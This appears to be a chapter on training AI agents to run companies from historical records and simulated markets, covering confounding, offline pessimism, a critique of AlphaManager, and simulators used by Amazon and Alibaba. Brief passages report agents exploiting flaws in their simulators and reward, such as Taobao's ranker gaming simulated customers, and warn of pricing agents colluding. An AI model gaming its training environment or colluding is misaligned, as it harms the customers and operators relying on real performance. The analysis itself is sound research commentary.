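Suppose the founder phones a few salons before every price change and raises the price only if they sound happy. In the records, 2% of salons cancel after a price rise and 3% cancel when the price stays the same. An agent that sees only the records will conclude that higher prices make customers more loyal. The salons' mood is a confounder, because it influenced both the decision and the result. More records of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in its mistake.

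*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple example to show how much worse this problem gets over a series of decisions. In business terms, half of all firms are in growing towns, where they succeed whether or not they advertise, and the rest are in shrinking towns, where they fail either way. Managers know which kind of town they are in, and each quarter they advertise with a probability of two-thirds in growing towns and one-third in shrinking ones. The records don't include the type of town.

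When the records cover only one quarter, successes outnumber failures 2 to 1 among firms that advertised. The ratio rises to 16 to 1 among firms that advertised four quarters in a row, and to 1,048,576 to 1 after 20 quarters. Constant advertising therefore appears to make success almost certain, even though it doesn't change a firm's 50% chance of succeeding.

The builder can't remove a hidden confounder's influence but can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Γ is the largest factor by which private information could change the odds of a decision. In the advertising example, the odds are 2 to 1 in growing towns and 1 to 2 in shrinking ones, so Γ is 4.

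Suppose half of a group of similar-looking firms borrowed money, and 60% of the borrowers prospered, compared with 40% of the others. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding, and borrowing raises a firm's chance of prospering by 20 percentage points. If Γ could be as high as 2, between 51% and 68% of all the firms would have prospered if they had all borrowed, and between 33% and 49% if none had, so borrowing still looks better. Once Γ exceeds 2.25, the two ranges overlap, and the records no longer show whether borrowing helps. Γ can't be estimated from the records, so someone who knows how the managers made their decisions has to judge which values are plausible.

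Namkoong and colleagues extended this approach to a series of decisions in which private information affects only one. In a simulated comparison of two sepsis treatments, their method could tell which was better up to a Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a cruder method. A company might fit this pattern if the founder agreed to a merger on instinct and the staff then followed a written integration plan. Pricing doesn't fit, because the founder phones salons before every change. Kallus and Zhou compute bounds for long-running problems in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020). But existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when a hidden factor persists over time, according to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022). Recording everything a founder thinks and does would leave fewer factors hidden,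 though nobody can record all their own reasons.

Even a recorded factor can mislead an agent if the builder doesn't remove its effect from the reward. In the stroke study, a learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors under standard evaluation, and the result became highly significant when Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration. But the reward was based on how disabled patients were after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were on arrival. Rhee then rewarded only the difference between each patient's outcome and the outcome predicted from their initial condition, and adjusted the penalty in the same way. The apparent gain shrank by three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

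A builder who rewards a company agent for raw profit risks the same error. Strong firms buy other companies and also earn high profits, so the agent may attribute the profits to the purchases. Rewarding profit above a forecast based on the firm's starting position would help, although Rhee estimates that a similar adjustment in the stroke data could also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect.

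### Playing safe with old data

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had almost no data on what happened without treatment, so it rated the untried option as potentially better. A company agent could similarly choose to stop paying suppliers when the firm is in crisis.

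The usual remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each action by its estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is larger when there are fewer records of that action. Suppose the founder's records cover three prices, monthly profit has a standard deviation of $10,000, and the margin is two standard errors.

| Price | Months on record | Average monthly profit | Margin | Pessimistic score |
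|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 64 | $30,000 | $2,500 | $27,500 |
| $45 | 36 | $33,000 | $3,300 | $29,700 |
| $60 | 1 | $41,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

An agent that trusted the averages would charge $60 on the strength of one good month. The pessimistic agent charges $45.

A pessimistic agent can combine the strengths of several managers rather than copying just one. If one of the firm's managers was good only at pricing and another only at hiring, the agent could combine the first's pricing with the second's hiring. Pessimism also reduces the data needed, because the records only have to cover the policy the agent ends up choosing rather than every policy it might consider.

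The drawback is that the agent stays close to past practice. Nobody has charged $50, so the margin on its estimate is unlimited and the agent will never choose that price, even if it is the best one. For the same reason, the agent would never start handling salons' payments. An agent that could experiment would have a reason to try both options to get the missing data, but an offline agent has to avoid them.

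Rhee compared five kinds of offline method, including conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, and none clearly improved on the doctors' choices. Those choices may already have been close to the best possible with the six treatments, or the methods may have been unable to find anything better in the records. The same ambiguity will affect anyone who trains an agent on company accounts, as AlphaManager does. If the agent recommends roughly what managers already do, the managers may have been right, or the agent may have had no evidence about anything else.

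### What a language model gets from reading

Before it runs a firm, a language model has already been trained on many cases, memoirs, company filings and news stories, which gives it more business knowledge than an agent could learn from the founder's records. It has learned, for example, that higher prices tend to drive customers away, that banks want to see cash-flow forecasts, and that suppliers often give discounts for large orders.

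A model trained on text learns to predict what people write. A chief executive's memoir credits the company's success to the executive's own judgement, and a company filing describes decisions in wording approved by lawyers. The model learns which decisions sound sensible and how people justify them, but it gets no measurement of what each decision caused unless a text reports a good experiment.

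Further training on success stories could make this worse. One offline method, the decision transformer, trains a model to predict an action from the situation and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that goes with it. Suppose 1,000 firms make the bet that succeeds 10% of the time, and another 1,000 play safe and earn a modest profit. Every firm with a huge return made the bet, so a model prompted with a huge return will recommend it, even though it fails 90% of the time. Telling a language model to act like a brilliant founder might have a similar effect.

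Language models already do well on written case questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. A second language model graded the answers against checklists based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88% of the criteria on average and gave a complete answer to half of the questions. The larger Claude Fable 5 scored about the same. The average score of OpenAI's models rose from 64% to 87% over roughly two years.

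The instructors' solutions are expert opinions about what a good analysis should contain, so an answer could satisfy every criterion and still recommend something that would have bankrupted the company. On finance questions, the models scored 86% when the company was real and 71% when it was fictional. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the real companies' figures in training. Across all subjects, though, the gap was only two points. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that in other recent tests, leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to adapt them or respond to competitors.

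Familiarity is a bigger problem when a test replays history. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run a simulated technology company from 1990 onwards, using only a briefing about the world up to each date. The company's scores tended to rise from one period to the next. But the judge, which was the same model, also found more signs of hindsight in the later periods, so Ghosh couldn't separate learning from remembering what had happened.

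Even with hindsight, the model didn't make bold decisions. In one run, a research memo for 1996 proposed ranking web pages by what people clicked on. The company built an exchange for business documents instead, kept the ranking idea as a side project, and dropped it in 1998. In another run, an internal critic set strict tests for every proposal, and the company ran pilot projects for fifty simulated years without building a product. The judge gave that company the highest average score for the historical periods. There were only four runs, but they suggest that a language model can get stuck near existing practice even without a statistical penalty for uncertainty.

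In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) came closer to testing whether models know what decisions cause. They asked ten language models to predict the effects of specific changes, such as cutting staff or adding an AI voice agent, in simulated bank call centres. On average, every model got the direction of every effect right, including some surprising ones. For example, coaching made more callers hang up because it took staff off the phones.

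The models were much worse at predicting the size of effects. They predicted that the voice agent would increase repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but the simulated increase was 0.10. They predicted that offering callbacks would shorten waits by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but the simulated reduction was 0.2. The simulator partly relies on assumptions about these effects, so the real errors could be smaller or larger. The models had also processed exaggerated claims from vendors, which might explain why they overestimated the benefits, but not why they overestimated the increase in repeat calls.

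Siddiqui and Perera also tested 12 models on 33 real changes, including software teams that adopted AI coding tools and government call centres that changed how they worked. They disguised the organisations and excluded a model's forecast for any change whose outcome it seemed to have already learned. At least eight of the models made better forecasts than a carefully calibrated guess that nothing would change. This is good evidence that what models learn from text carries over to real decisions.

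The booking firm still needs to know how large an effect is. A price of $50 is better than $40 in the long run if monthly cancellations rise from 2% to 2.2%, but worse if they rise to 3%. A model that correctly predicts more cancellations but overstates the increase fivefold would lead the firm to turn down a profitable price rise.

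## An attempt on five decades of US company accounts

Public companies in the United States publish accounts every quarter, providing far more records than one founder could. *AlphaManager*, a March 2025 working paper by the finance researchers Murillo Campello, Lin William Cong and Luofeng Zhou, uses those accounts to train an agent that sets a company's financial policy. The researchers report that the agent's decisions would have raised market value by about 10% more per quarter than the real managers' decisions did. They estimated this using their own model of how companies respond to decisions, rather than by observing companies that followed the agent's advice.

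### Nine numbers each quarter

The data contain 784,460 records, each covering one company for one quarter. They span 20,485 companies from 1976 to 2023, excluding financial firms and utilities. The number of records is about the same as the number of attempts in 31 of Xiaomi's training steps. The researchers added share prices, trading volumes and an index of financial conditions in the wider economy.

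The agent makes nine decisions per quarter. It sets the company's debt and cash holdings. It also chooses how much to spend on equipment and buildings, research, acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks, and how much to raise from new debt and from new shares.

The agent's job is closer to a finance director's than a chief executive's, because it can't set a price, hire anyone, design a product or choose which company to buy. Managers also don't fully control all nine numbers. For example, a company's cash at the end of a quarter depends partly on whether its customers paid.

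The data also contain little about failure. Each training example needs a quarter and the one after it, so a bankrupt company's last quarter drops out. The agent can learn from companies that shrink but not from the collapse itself, and its reward does not directly penalise bankruptcy.

### One network predicts and another decides

The first neural network, the predictor, takes a company's current and recent accounts, the state of the economy and the nine decisions for the coming quarter, and predicts how 14 quantities will change, including sales, assets and market value. The researchers trained it on data up to 1991 and tested it on the first quarter of 1992. They then added that quarter to the training data, tested the predictor on the next one, and continued in this way to 2023.

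The second network is the agent's policy, which turns a company's situation into nine decisions. These are random at first. The predictor estimates their results, and training adjusts the policy to improve the estimated results. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of four goals: growth in the market value of the company's shares or in its enterprise value, over the next quarter or the next two years. Enterprise value here is roughly the market value of the shares plus everything the company owes.

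An agent trained this way will look for decisions that the predictor wrongly thinks are excellent. To limit this, the researchers trained ten more predictors with different random starting points and slightly different designs. The agent then maximises

*J* = Σₜ minᵢ *r*ᵢ(*X*ₜ, *g*(*X*ₜ)) − δ × max{0, maxₜ *B*(*X*ₜ, *g*(*X*ₜ)) − θ}

Here *X*ₜ is the company's predicted situation in quarter *t*, *g*(*X*ₜ) is the policy's nine decisions, and *r*ᵢ is the growth that predictor *i* forecasts from them. The agent counts only the lowest forecast for each quarter and adds these up over its horizon. If three predictors forecast growth of 6%, 4% and −1% for a plan, the agent counts −1%. It would prefer a plan with forecasts of 3%, 2% and 2%, which counts as 2%.

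*B* measures how much the predictors disagree. It is the squared gap between their highest and lowest forecasts, averaged over the quantities they predict. The predictors tend to agree about familiar decisions and diverge on unusual ones, so a high *B* is a sign that the records offer little guidance.

The limit on disagreement, θ, equals α plus β times the predictors' disagreement about what would happen if the company repeated last quarter's decisions, so a company in an unusual situation gets a looser limit. The penalty weight δ is 10 million, so exceeding the limit by 0.000001 incurs a penalty of 10. That is far more than the agent could gain from any plausible growth, so exceeding the limit is effectively forbidden.

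The researchers' method for choosing α and β is a weakness. They start with a strict limit. If the long-term agent's average reward after the penalty isn't positive, they loosen the limit and train again, looking for limits that allow "positive and reasonable long-term performance". Predicted growth is therefore positive partly because of how they chose the limits.

The system is small. Each main network has about 266,000 parameters, and the longest training run took 80 hours on a single GPU.

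### What the predictor gets right

The researchers measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. A perfect predictor scores 100%. One that is only as accurate as always guessing the pre-1992 average scores zero, and a less accurate one scores below zero. The researchers compared predictions that used companies' actual decisions with predictions that assumed each company had repeated its decisions from the previous quarter.

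| Growth in | R² assuming repeated decisions | R² with actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −15.68% | 64.72% |
| Sales | 28.71% | 31.47% |
| Enterprise value | −12.25% | 10.17% |
| Market value | −10.12% | 3.23% |

The high score for assets may partly reflect arithmetic rather than any learning about good management. If a company borrows $100 million and keeps it as cash, its assets rise by $100 million, so a predictor given the new debt and cash can calculate much of the growth.

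The predictor barely works for market value, which matters most for the agent. With an R² of 3.23%, its typical error is only 1.6% smaller than that of someone who always guesses the average. Slides on *AlphaManager* for the American Finance Association's 2026 meeting give a better figure of 7.07%, but even that reduces the typical error by only 3.6%. Low scores are normal for anything that depends on share prices, and a slight ability to predict them can be valuable to an investor who spreads money over thousands of companies, but a manager has only one company.

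### Gains that exist only in the model

The researchers calculate the agent's gains by using the predictor to estimate what would have happened if each company had followed the agent's decisions. They therefore use the predictor's forecasts both to train the agent and to calculate its final score.

This tends to exaggerate the gains even if the predictor's errors average zero. Suppose the booking firm has 100 equally good plans, and the forecast for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan with the best forecast will look about 12.5 points better than average purely because of error. Using the lowest of several predictors' forecasts helps only when the predictors make different mistakes.

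The reported gains are also suspiciously large. If the agent outperformed a company's real managers by 8.73% every quarter, the company would be worth about 95% more after two years than under those managers. Quarterly share returns in the data have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If market value varies by a similar amount, an R² of 3.23% implies that sound predictions would typically differ from the average by only about 5 points, which is half the agent's average gain over one quarter.

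The figures vary between accounts of the work, and even within the paper.

| Goal | Paper's introduction | Paper's results section | 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, next quarter | 10.07% | 12.02% | 8.44% |
| Market value, two years | 8.73% | 8.73% | 8.73% |
| Enterprise value, next quarter | 4.43% | 6.01% | 10.19% |
| Enterprise value, two years | 2.71% | 4.43% | 4.43% |

The predicted gains, all given as quarterly averages, also depend heavily on the period. For manufacturers under the two-year enterprise value goal, they average 0.71% between the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, and 13.58% after the 2008 crisis.

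### Raising money counts as growth

The reward also has a flaw unrelated to the predictor. It uses market value, which the researchers define as the number of shares times the share price. If a company worth $100 million sells $10 million of new shares at a fair price and puts the money in the bank, its market value rises by 10%, but its existing shareholders are no richer. All four agents issue more shares than real managers did.

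Enterprise value has a similar problem. The researchers include what the company owes but don't subtract its cash, so borrowing $10 million and leaving it in the bank raises enterprise value by $10 million. The agent that maximises next quarter's market value borrows less than real managers did, while the one that maximises next quarter's enterprise value borrows the same or slightly more. The researchers attribute the difference to the benefits of debt, but the way they calculate enterprise value could explain at least part of it.

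Raising money can't explain everything the agents do, because three of the four also pay higher dividends, which take money out of the company. Still, the return on each share would have been a better reward. The predictor already forecasts it, and selling new shares at a fair price doesn't raise it.

### Short-term and long-term agents

All four agents buy more companies and hold more cash than real managers did, but they differ on debt, research and dividends. A second version of *AlphaManager*, from the same month, describes these differences most clearly.

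| Goal | New debt | Debt relative to assets | Research | Dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, next quarter | Less | Lower | More | More |
| Enterprise value, next quarter | Same or slightly more | About the same | More | More |
| Market value, two years | Slightly more | Lower | Less | More |
| Enterprise value, two years | More | Slightly higher, but lower since the 2008 crisis | Less | Slightly less |

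The introduction to one version of the paper says that short-term agents use more debt and that this doesn't pay in the long run. The detailed results don't support such a simple rule, and the claim doesn't appear in the other version.

The short-term agents spend more on research and the long-term agents spend less. Most people would expect the opposite, since executives admit to cutting research to meet quarterly targets. Most research may take longer than two years to pay off, in which case the "long-term" agents' horizon would include its cost but not its benefit. The short-term agents' preference may come from confounding, because companies with exciting prospects both spend heavily on research and rise in value.

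Another odd result is that the short-term agent for market value beats the long-term one even over longer periods. The researchers attribute this to the disagreement limit, which the short-term agent has to stay within for only one quarter, so it can make decisions whose later effects are very uncertain. When they reduce each agent's growth to allow for disagreement, the long-term agent does better over longer periods.

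That comparison depends on the formula used for the reduction. The paper's formula adds 1 to the growth rate, divides by the square root of the factor by which disagreement has risen, and subtracts 1. If disagreement has doubled, growth of 10% becomes −22%. The formula in May 2025 slides on *AlphaManager* divides the growth rate itself, which would turn 10% into 7%.

### Working out what managers wanted

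The agent may beat real managers on market value because the managers were pursuing a different goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate that goal from their decisions. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu's *Inverse Optimization* defines it as estimating the reward function of a reinforcement learning problem.

Cong (2026), in *AI for Finance*, sets this up as a search for the goal *r* that solves

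minᵣ max_g E[Σₜ (*r*(*X*ₜ, *g*(*X*ₜ)) − *r*(*X*ₜ, *u*ₜ*))]

where *u*ₜ* is what the managers did. For each possible goal, an agent finds the policy that beats the managers by as much as possible. The search then picks the goal for which this advantage is smallest. If managers had pursued that goal perfectly, the advantage would be zero. The advantage is also zero for a goal that gives every outcome the same score, so the researchers have to restrict the search to sensible candidates.

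So far the researchers have tried only a simple version. They found the weighted average of their four agents' decisions that came closest to what managers did, and it explained about 10% of the variation. They say the remaining 90% reflects either goals outside the four or a relationship that a weighted average can't capture.

The paper gives three possible reasons for the agent's advantage: managers lack skill, they have other goals, or they face constraints that aren't in the data. A fourth possibility is that the predictor is wrong. It is hard to tell from the records which explanation is right. For example, if a bank refused to lend to the booking firm, someone using inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the founder dislikes debt.

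Investment funds may be an easier place to start than companies. Market prices show what a fund would have earned from shares it didn't buy, at least if its trades are too small to move prices, but there is no similar record of what a company would have earned from a merger it rejected. Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025) trained a related kind of model on the portfolios of 1,436 US mutual funds and reported evidence that it revealed objectives the managers had not disclosed.

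### Good managers hide the evidence

In a discussion of *AlphaManager*, Rik Sen of the University of Georgia called the method innovative and groundbreaking, but asked what would have to be true for it to learn the effects of decisions. One requirement is that managers make mistakes.

Suppose the booking firm should spend $5,000 a month on advertising when demand is low and $10,000 when it is high. The founder always does this, so the records never show what happens when the firm spends the wrong amount. Profit is $20,000 in months with low demand and $50,000 in the others. A predictor in which profit depends only on demand would fit every record perfectly, and so would one in which each extra dollar of advertising adds $6 of profit. An agent trained with the first would learn to stop advertising, while one trained with the second would learn to spend without limit.

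Real managers make mistakes, so the predictor can learn something about the effects of decisions. But, as Sen points out, it learns this only from the managers who choose imperfectly, and their companies may differ from the rest.

Sen also warned about hidden confounders and noted that badly measured conditions cause a milder version of the same problem. Sen added that the method assumes decisions take effect fairly soon. The predictor looks back only four quarters, so it could easily miss a research project that pays off after ten.

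Share prices can also hide the effect of a good decision. If investors learn of the decision at once, the price rises immediately and later growth does not reflect it, so the predictor could find no effect. It would learn more from companies whose prices respond slowly. The agent's reported gains under the two-year enterprise value goal come mainly from small, rarely traded companies, whose prices are most likely to lag behind the news.

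### Can confounded data be a "plus"?

The researchers claim that confounding is "a plus — not a challenge" for their approach. They argue that the variables in their data carry information about the missing ones. For example, a company's debt partly reveals how risky the company is and how willing banks are to lend to it.

That is a good argument for forecasting companies whose managers carry on as usual, but it fails when an agent starts changing the decisions. Suppose banks lend mostly to sound companies, so companies with more debt tend to do better. The predictor can then use debt as a sign of soundness. If the agent makes a weak company borrow, the predictor will predict that it does as well as the sound ones, even though the loan hasn't made it any sounder. The paper concedes that this kind of training can't identify causes.

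The disagreement penalty doesn't solve this, because all eleven predictors learn from the same records and can all make the same mistake about debt. The penalty protects the agent from decisions that few companies have tried, but it can't detect when the predictors have all misread a common pattern. Sen also doubted that disagreement would always reveal when a question can't be answered from the data.

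The researchers also suggest adding artificial records based on economic theory or on careful studies of cause and effect, and giving these records more weight where the predictors disagree. This could help with rare decisions, but it would do little to correct the debt example, because the predictors already agree about it.

### A test with a known answer

Sen recommended trying the method first on simulated companies, where researchers know the true effect of every decision. The 2026 slides on *AlphaManager* include such a test, based on a 1997 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole in which an entrepreneur needs outside money for a project. The entrepreneur decides how hard to work and what share of the proceeds to keep, and an investor who can't see the effort accepts or rejects the deal. Researchers can calculate the best decisions in this model exactly. With the disagreement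 penalty, the agent's decisions had a correlation of over 93% with the best ones, even when conditions differed from those in the training data.

This is evidence that the method can learn a sensible policy, but the problem is much easier than running a company. The entrepreneur makes two choices about one project, whereas the main agent makes nine choices every quarter for years. Sen had suggested including models in which decisions affect later decisions. A high correlation doesn't measure how much money the errors cost. An entrepreneur who always asks for slightly too much could have a correlation of 100% with the best policy and still have every deal rejected.

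Even a predictor that had learned the true effects of past decisions could become wrong once companies acted on its advice. If thousands of them issued shares because the agent recommended it, investors might interpret a share issue differently than before. Cong makes a similar point about a "frozen simulator", which keeps applying the old responses after people have changed their behaviour.

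## Building a simulated market to train in

The booking firm's agent needs far more practice than one firm's history can supply, so the builder has to write a program that returns a result for every action the agent might try. If the agent raises the price to $50, the program must work out how many salons leave and whether the rival raises its price too. If the agent cuts the support team, the program must work out which remaining employees resign. It also needs rules for when suppliers demand payment in advance and when the bank stops lending. Nobody has taken most of these actions, so no records exist of their results.

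How hard it is to build a simulated market depends mostly on how much the outside world reacts to the agent. If it hardly reacts, the builder can replay historical data and change only the agent's part in it. Otherwise, the builder has to model how customers and rivals respond.

### Replaying demand at Amazon

A retailer that orders 500 umbrellas instead of 300 doesn't change how many people want an umbrella that week. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) used this fact to turn Amazon's sales history into a simulator. The simulator replayed each product's demand, price and purchase cost week by week, let the agent choose how much to order, and calculated how much stock it would have had left. The reward was revenue from sales minus the cost of orders. The simulator treated prices as outside the agent's control because the retailer matches its competitors' prices.

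Sales records understate demand when a product runs out, so the researchers used page views to estimate how many more would have sold. Suppose 1,000 people look at an umbrella in a week. The first 600 see it in stock and buy 60 umbrellas, and the other 400 find it sold out. If the later visitors would have bought at the same 10% rate, demand was 100 rather than 60.

Replay avoids the problem that makes importance sampling useless over long histories. The old buyers' orders don't have to match the agent's, because an order changes only the stock, which the simulator can calculate. Every product's history can therefore be used to evaluate every policy. Madeka and colleagues prove a formula which implies that the histories of 80,000 independent products are enough to estimate the values of a million policies at once, each to within about 1% of the range of possible returns, with 95% confidence.

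The agent trained on two years of data. In a test on 19 later weeks, it earned 79% of what a buyer with perfect foresight would have earned. A standard formula, which weighs the cost of running out against the cost of leftovers, earned 65%. A simple adjustment raised this to 74%, so the agent's advantage over a well-tuned formula was fairly small.

Amazon then tested the agent on real orders for 10,000 products over 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to the agent or to the existing system, which used the standard formula. The agent held about 12% less stock, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and revenue didn't change detectably. This is good evidence that the policy worked outside the simulator, even though the simulator assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order. The researchers warn that such an assumption can mislead, because a policy that overbuys might do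 better in reality, where its extra stock would cover missed deliveries.

### Larger deployments, and a case where replay fails

Alibaba has gone further with a similar method. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replayed 90-day histories of 55,000 products to train and tune a policy for the company's Tmall shopping site. The network chooses a target stock level, and the system orders the difference between the target and the stock held or on its way. If the target is 500 and that stock totals 480, it orders 20. This prevents obvious mistakes, such as a huge order for a product with a full warehouse. It also makes training easier to set up. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one common training method beat a competing approach after seven trial configurations with this structure, compared with 32 without it.

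Alibaba first tried the policy in July 2024 on a tenth of its imported products, which it picked because their stock was badly managed. The average time that goods sat in stock fell by 9.5 days compared with other imports. After a much wider rollout in April 2025, it fell by one day for imports and two for domestic goods, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out. The later figures are a better guide to the policy's effect because the pilot products had unusual room for improvement, but they rely on a simulation of what the old system would have done. Alibaba values the saving at about 13 million yuan a year. By October 2025, the policy was placing orders for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *ORPR* (2025) describes a smaller deployment at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where a model manages 331 products and has reduced costs compared with similar products.

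Replay stops working as soon as the agent's decisions affect what customers see. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Amazon, where an agent might choose which warehouse gets the stock as well as how much to buy. Suppose the company has always kept ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. If the agent puts five in each city, customers in Los Angeles see an earlier delivery date and more of them buy, but the records contain no Los Angeles customers who were shown that date.

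The researchers trained a network to predict which warehouse would ship each order and at what cost. Its forecasts were accurate for the first half of 2024, which wasn't in its training data, but Amazon was still placing stock in its usual way during that period. To check the forecasts for unfamiliar placements, the researchers propose replaying individual page visits through Amazon's delivery software. They assume that a visitor who bought with a two-day delivery promise would also have bought with a one-day promise. The software is too slow and expensive for the agent to practise in, but its results could be used to check the network and train it further.

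### Learning the customers as well

Alibaba had tried to simulate customers' reactions several years earlier. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted to train an agent to rank search results on the shopping site Taobao. They first ran a random ranking policy on part of the real site and collected about 400 million records. Random rankings can't depend on anything hidden about the customer, so no confounder could bias the simulator.

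One network learned to generate customers and their search requests. A second learned to act as those customers, who could buy something, turn the page or leave. A third learned to tell simulated visits from real ones. The second network received a higher reward when the third couldn't tell them apart. The ranking agent then trained on the simulated customers. On the real site, it brought in over 2% more revenue than policies trained directly on the records.

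Without restrictions, the agent also learned to exploit the simulator, and could find rankings that sold well to simulated customers but badly to real ones. The researchers reduced this by shrinking the reward for any action more extreme than most of those in the records, which improved sales on the real site. The policy's advantage also shrank progressively in simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. A policy trained with a cruder imitation of customers did worse than a random policy in the last of these.

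Taobao's simulated customers were also simpler than the booking firm's would have to be. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes them for responding to a list of 27 numbers rather than to actual products, and because the agent's choices don't affect what a customer does in the next round. The booking firm's simulated salons would have to remember bad treatment from one month to the next, as real salons do.

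### What happens when a rival responds

Suppose the booking firm starts selling packs of text-message reminders, which cost it $4 each. One rival sells the same packs. If the firm charges *p* and the rival charges *r*, the firm's monthly sales are

100 − 20*p* + 15*r*

Both firms now charge $10, so the booking firm sells 50 packs and makes $300. In a simulator that replays the rival's past price, the agent will find that $8.25 is best, because the firm would sell 85 packs and make $361, or $61 more than now. But if the real rival matches the cut, the firm will sell only 59 packs and make $250, which is $50 less than now.

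The best price depends entirely on what the builder assumes about the rival.

| Simulated rival | Price the agent learns | Profit in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps charging $10 | $8.25 | $361 |
| Always matches the agent's price | $12.00 | $320 |
| Has the same costs and demand, and both firms keep choosing the best reply to the other's last price | $7.20 | $205 |

An agent that trained against a matching rival would charge $12. If the real rival then stayed at $10, the firm would sell only 10 packs and make $80.

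Old records may not show which assumption is right. If the two firms have always changed their prices together, the records show only that sales fall by 5 packs when both prices rise by a dollar. A simulator in which customers ignore the rival's price and buy 5 fewer packs for each dollar the firm adds to its own price would fit those records perfectly.

### When customers and rivals learn too

People also change how they respond once they notice a new policy. Suppose the booking firm has always offered 20% off in January, and each sale has brought in 300 salons. A simulator fitted to those records will predict about 300 new salons for any month with a discount, so the agent will offer one every month. Salons will soon learn they needn't hurry, and some existing subscribers will cancel and rejoin at the lower price.

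Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that governments couldn't safely predict the effects of a new policy from behaviour under an old one. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes the behaviour the forecast relies on. The builder of the booking firm's simulator would likewise have to model why salons sign up when they do, including what they expect next month's price to be. Fitting the simulator to data from more Januaries wouldn't help.

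Rivals may be training agents of their own. In the reminder example, a $1 price cut wins 20 sales if the rival does nothing. If the rival tries a $1 cut in the same month, the gain is only 5, and if it tries a $1 rise, the gain is 35. An agent that can't see the rival's experiments will find it hard to tell how much its own customers care about price.

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) studies this effect in a simulated stock market based on data for ten US shares. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, and each one's trades moved the price. They correctly learned to buy more when the public signals were favourable. But as more of them traded at once, each agent's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from, and their profits fell further below those of ideal traders who understood the market. The researchers conclude that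 tests on fixed historical data can overstate how well such agents will do. They ruled out collusion by preventing the agents from reacting to one another's past trades, but a builder who trains several pricing agents together would also have to watch for it.

A simulator can include rivals that learn, as *CEO Arena* (2026) does by placing several agent-run companies in the same market. But rivals trained alongside the booking firm's agent may end up behaving in ways that no real competitor does. Mixing them with rivals that have fixed strategies, careless rivals and old versions of the agent would make training depend less on any one opponent.

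### Rules, records or language models

The most common way to build a simulated company is to write explicit rules for how the market behaves, as CEO-Bench does. Many of the numbers can come from public data. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an export business. Its products, supplier prices, minimum orders and delivery times come from listings on Alibaba.com, and its tariff shocks are based on actual tariff changes between the United States and China. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a fruit and vegetable wholesaler without using any company's private records. It takes demand patterns from a public retail dataset, price differences from US government reports and shelf lives from a university's storage guides.

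People's reactions are much harder to look up. In the wholesaler simulator, a restaurant that receives 10% less than it ordered for three weeks cuts its later orders by two-thirds. If real restaurants cut theirs by only a tenth, an agent trained there would spend far too much on avoiding short deliveries. A simulator's rules also tend to have abrupt thresholds. If simulated salons start to leave only after three days without support, an agent can learn to close the support desk for two days out of every three.

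The second method is to fit the simulator to a company's records. Siddiqui and Perera did this for the bank call centres in which they tested models' forecasts. They estimated how often customers called, how long calls took and how long callers would wait, using one bank's records from January to June 1999. When they gave the simulator the actual calls and staffing levels, it reproduced the first bank's overall results for the rest of 1999 and a different bank's from 2001 to 2003.

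That supports the simulator's predictions about staffing and opening hours, which follow from the length of the queue. It doesn't test the predictions about an AI voice agent, because neither bank had one. Based on a customer survey, Siddiqui and Perera assumed that the voice agent would resolve between 14% and 36% of calls, and they had to guess a wide range for the share of callers who would agree to use it. A simulator can therefore pass its tests even when its predictions about the most important decision rest on guesses.

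The third method is to have language models play the customers and suppliers. In Vending-Bench, they play suppliers who haggle by email. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to simulate the whole environment, including the replies from software tools and the final reward. Developers then don't have to build each tool, and a simulated supplier can respond to an offer that no programmer expected.

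Simulating the salons can be expensive, though. If 2,000 simulated salons each read and write 1,000 tokens a month, one year of trading takes 24 million tokens, which costs $2.40 at 10 cents per million. Running as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed would cost about $13 million. The builder could reduce this to around $320,000 by having 50 salons stand in for the rest, but the agent would then have fewer kinds of salon to learn from.

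| | Explicit rules | Models fitted to records | Language models as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reactions | The builder's estimates | Past customers | What people have written |
| Main cost | Expert time | Good data, ideally from experiments | Running the models |
| Likely fault to exploit | Thresholds and missing consequences | Confident errors about unfamiliar actions | Gullible or overly agreeable characters |

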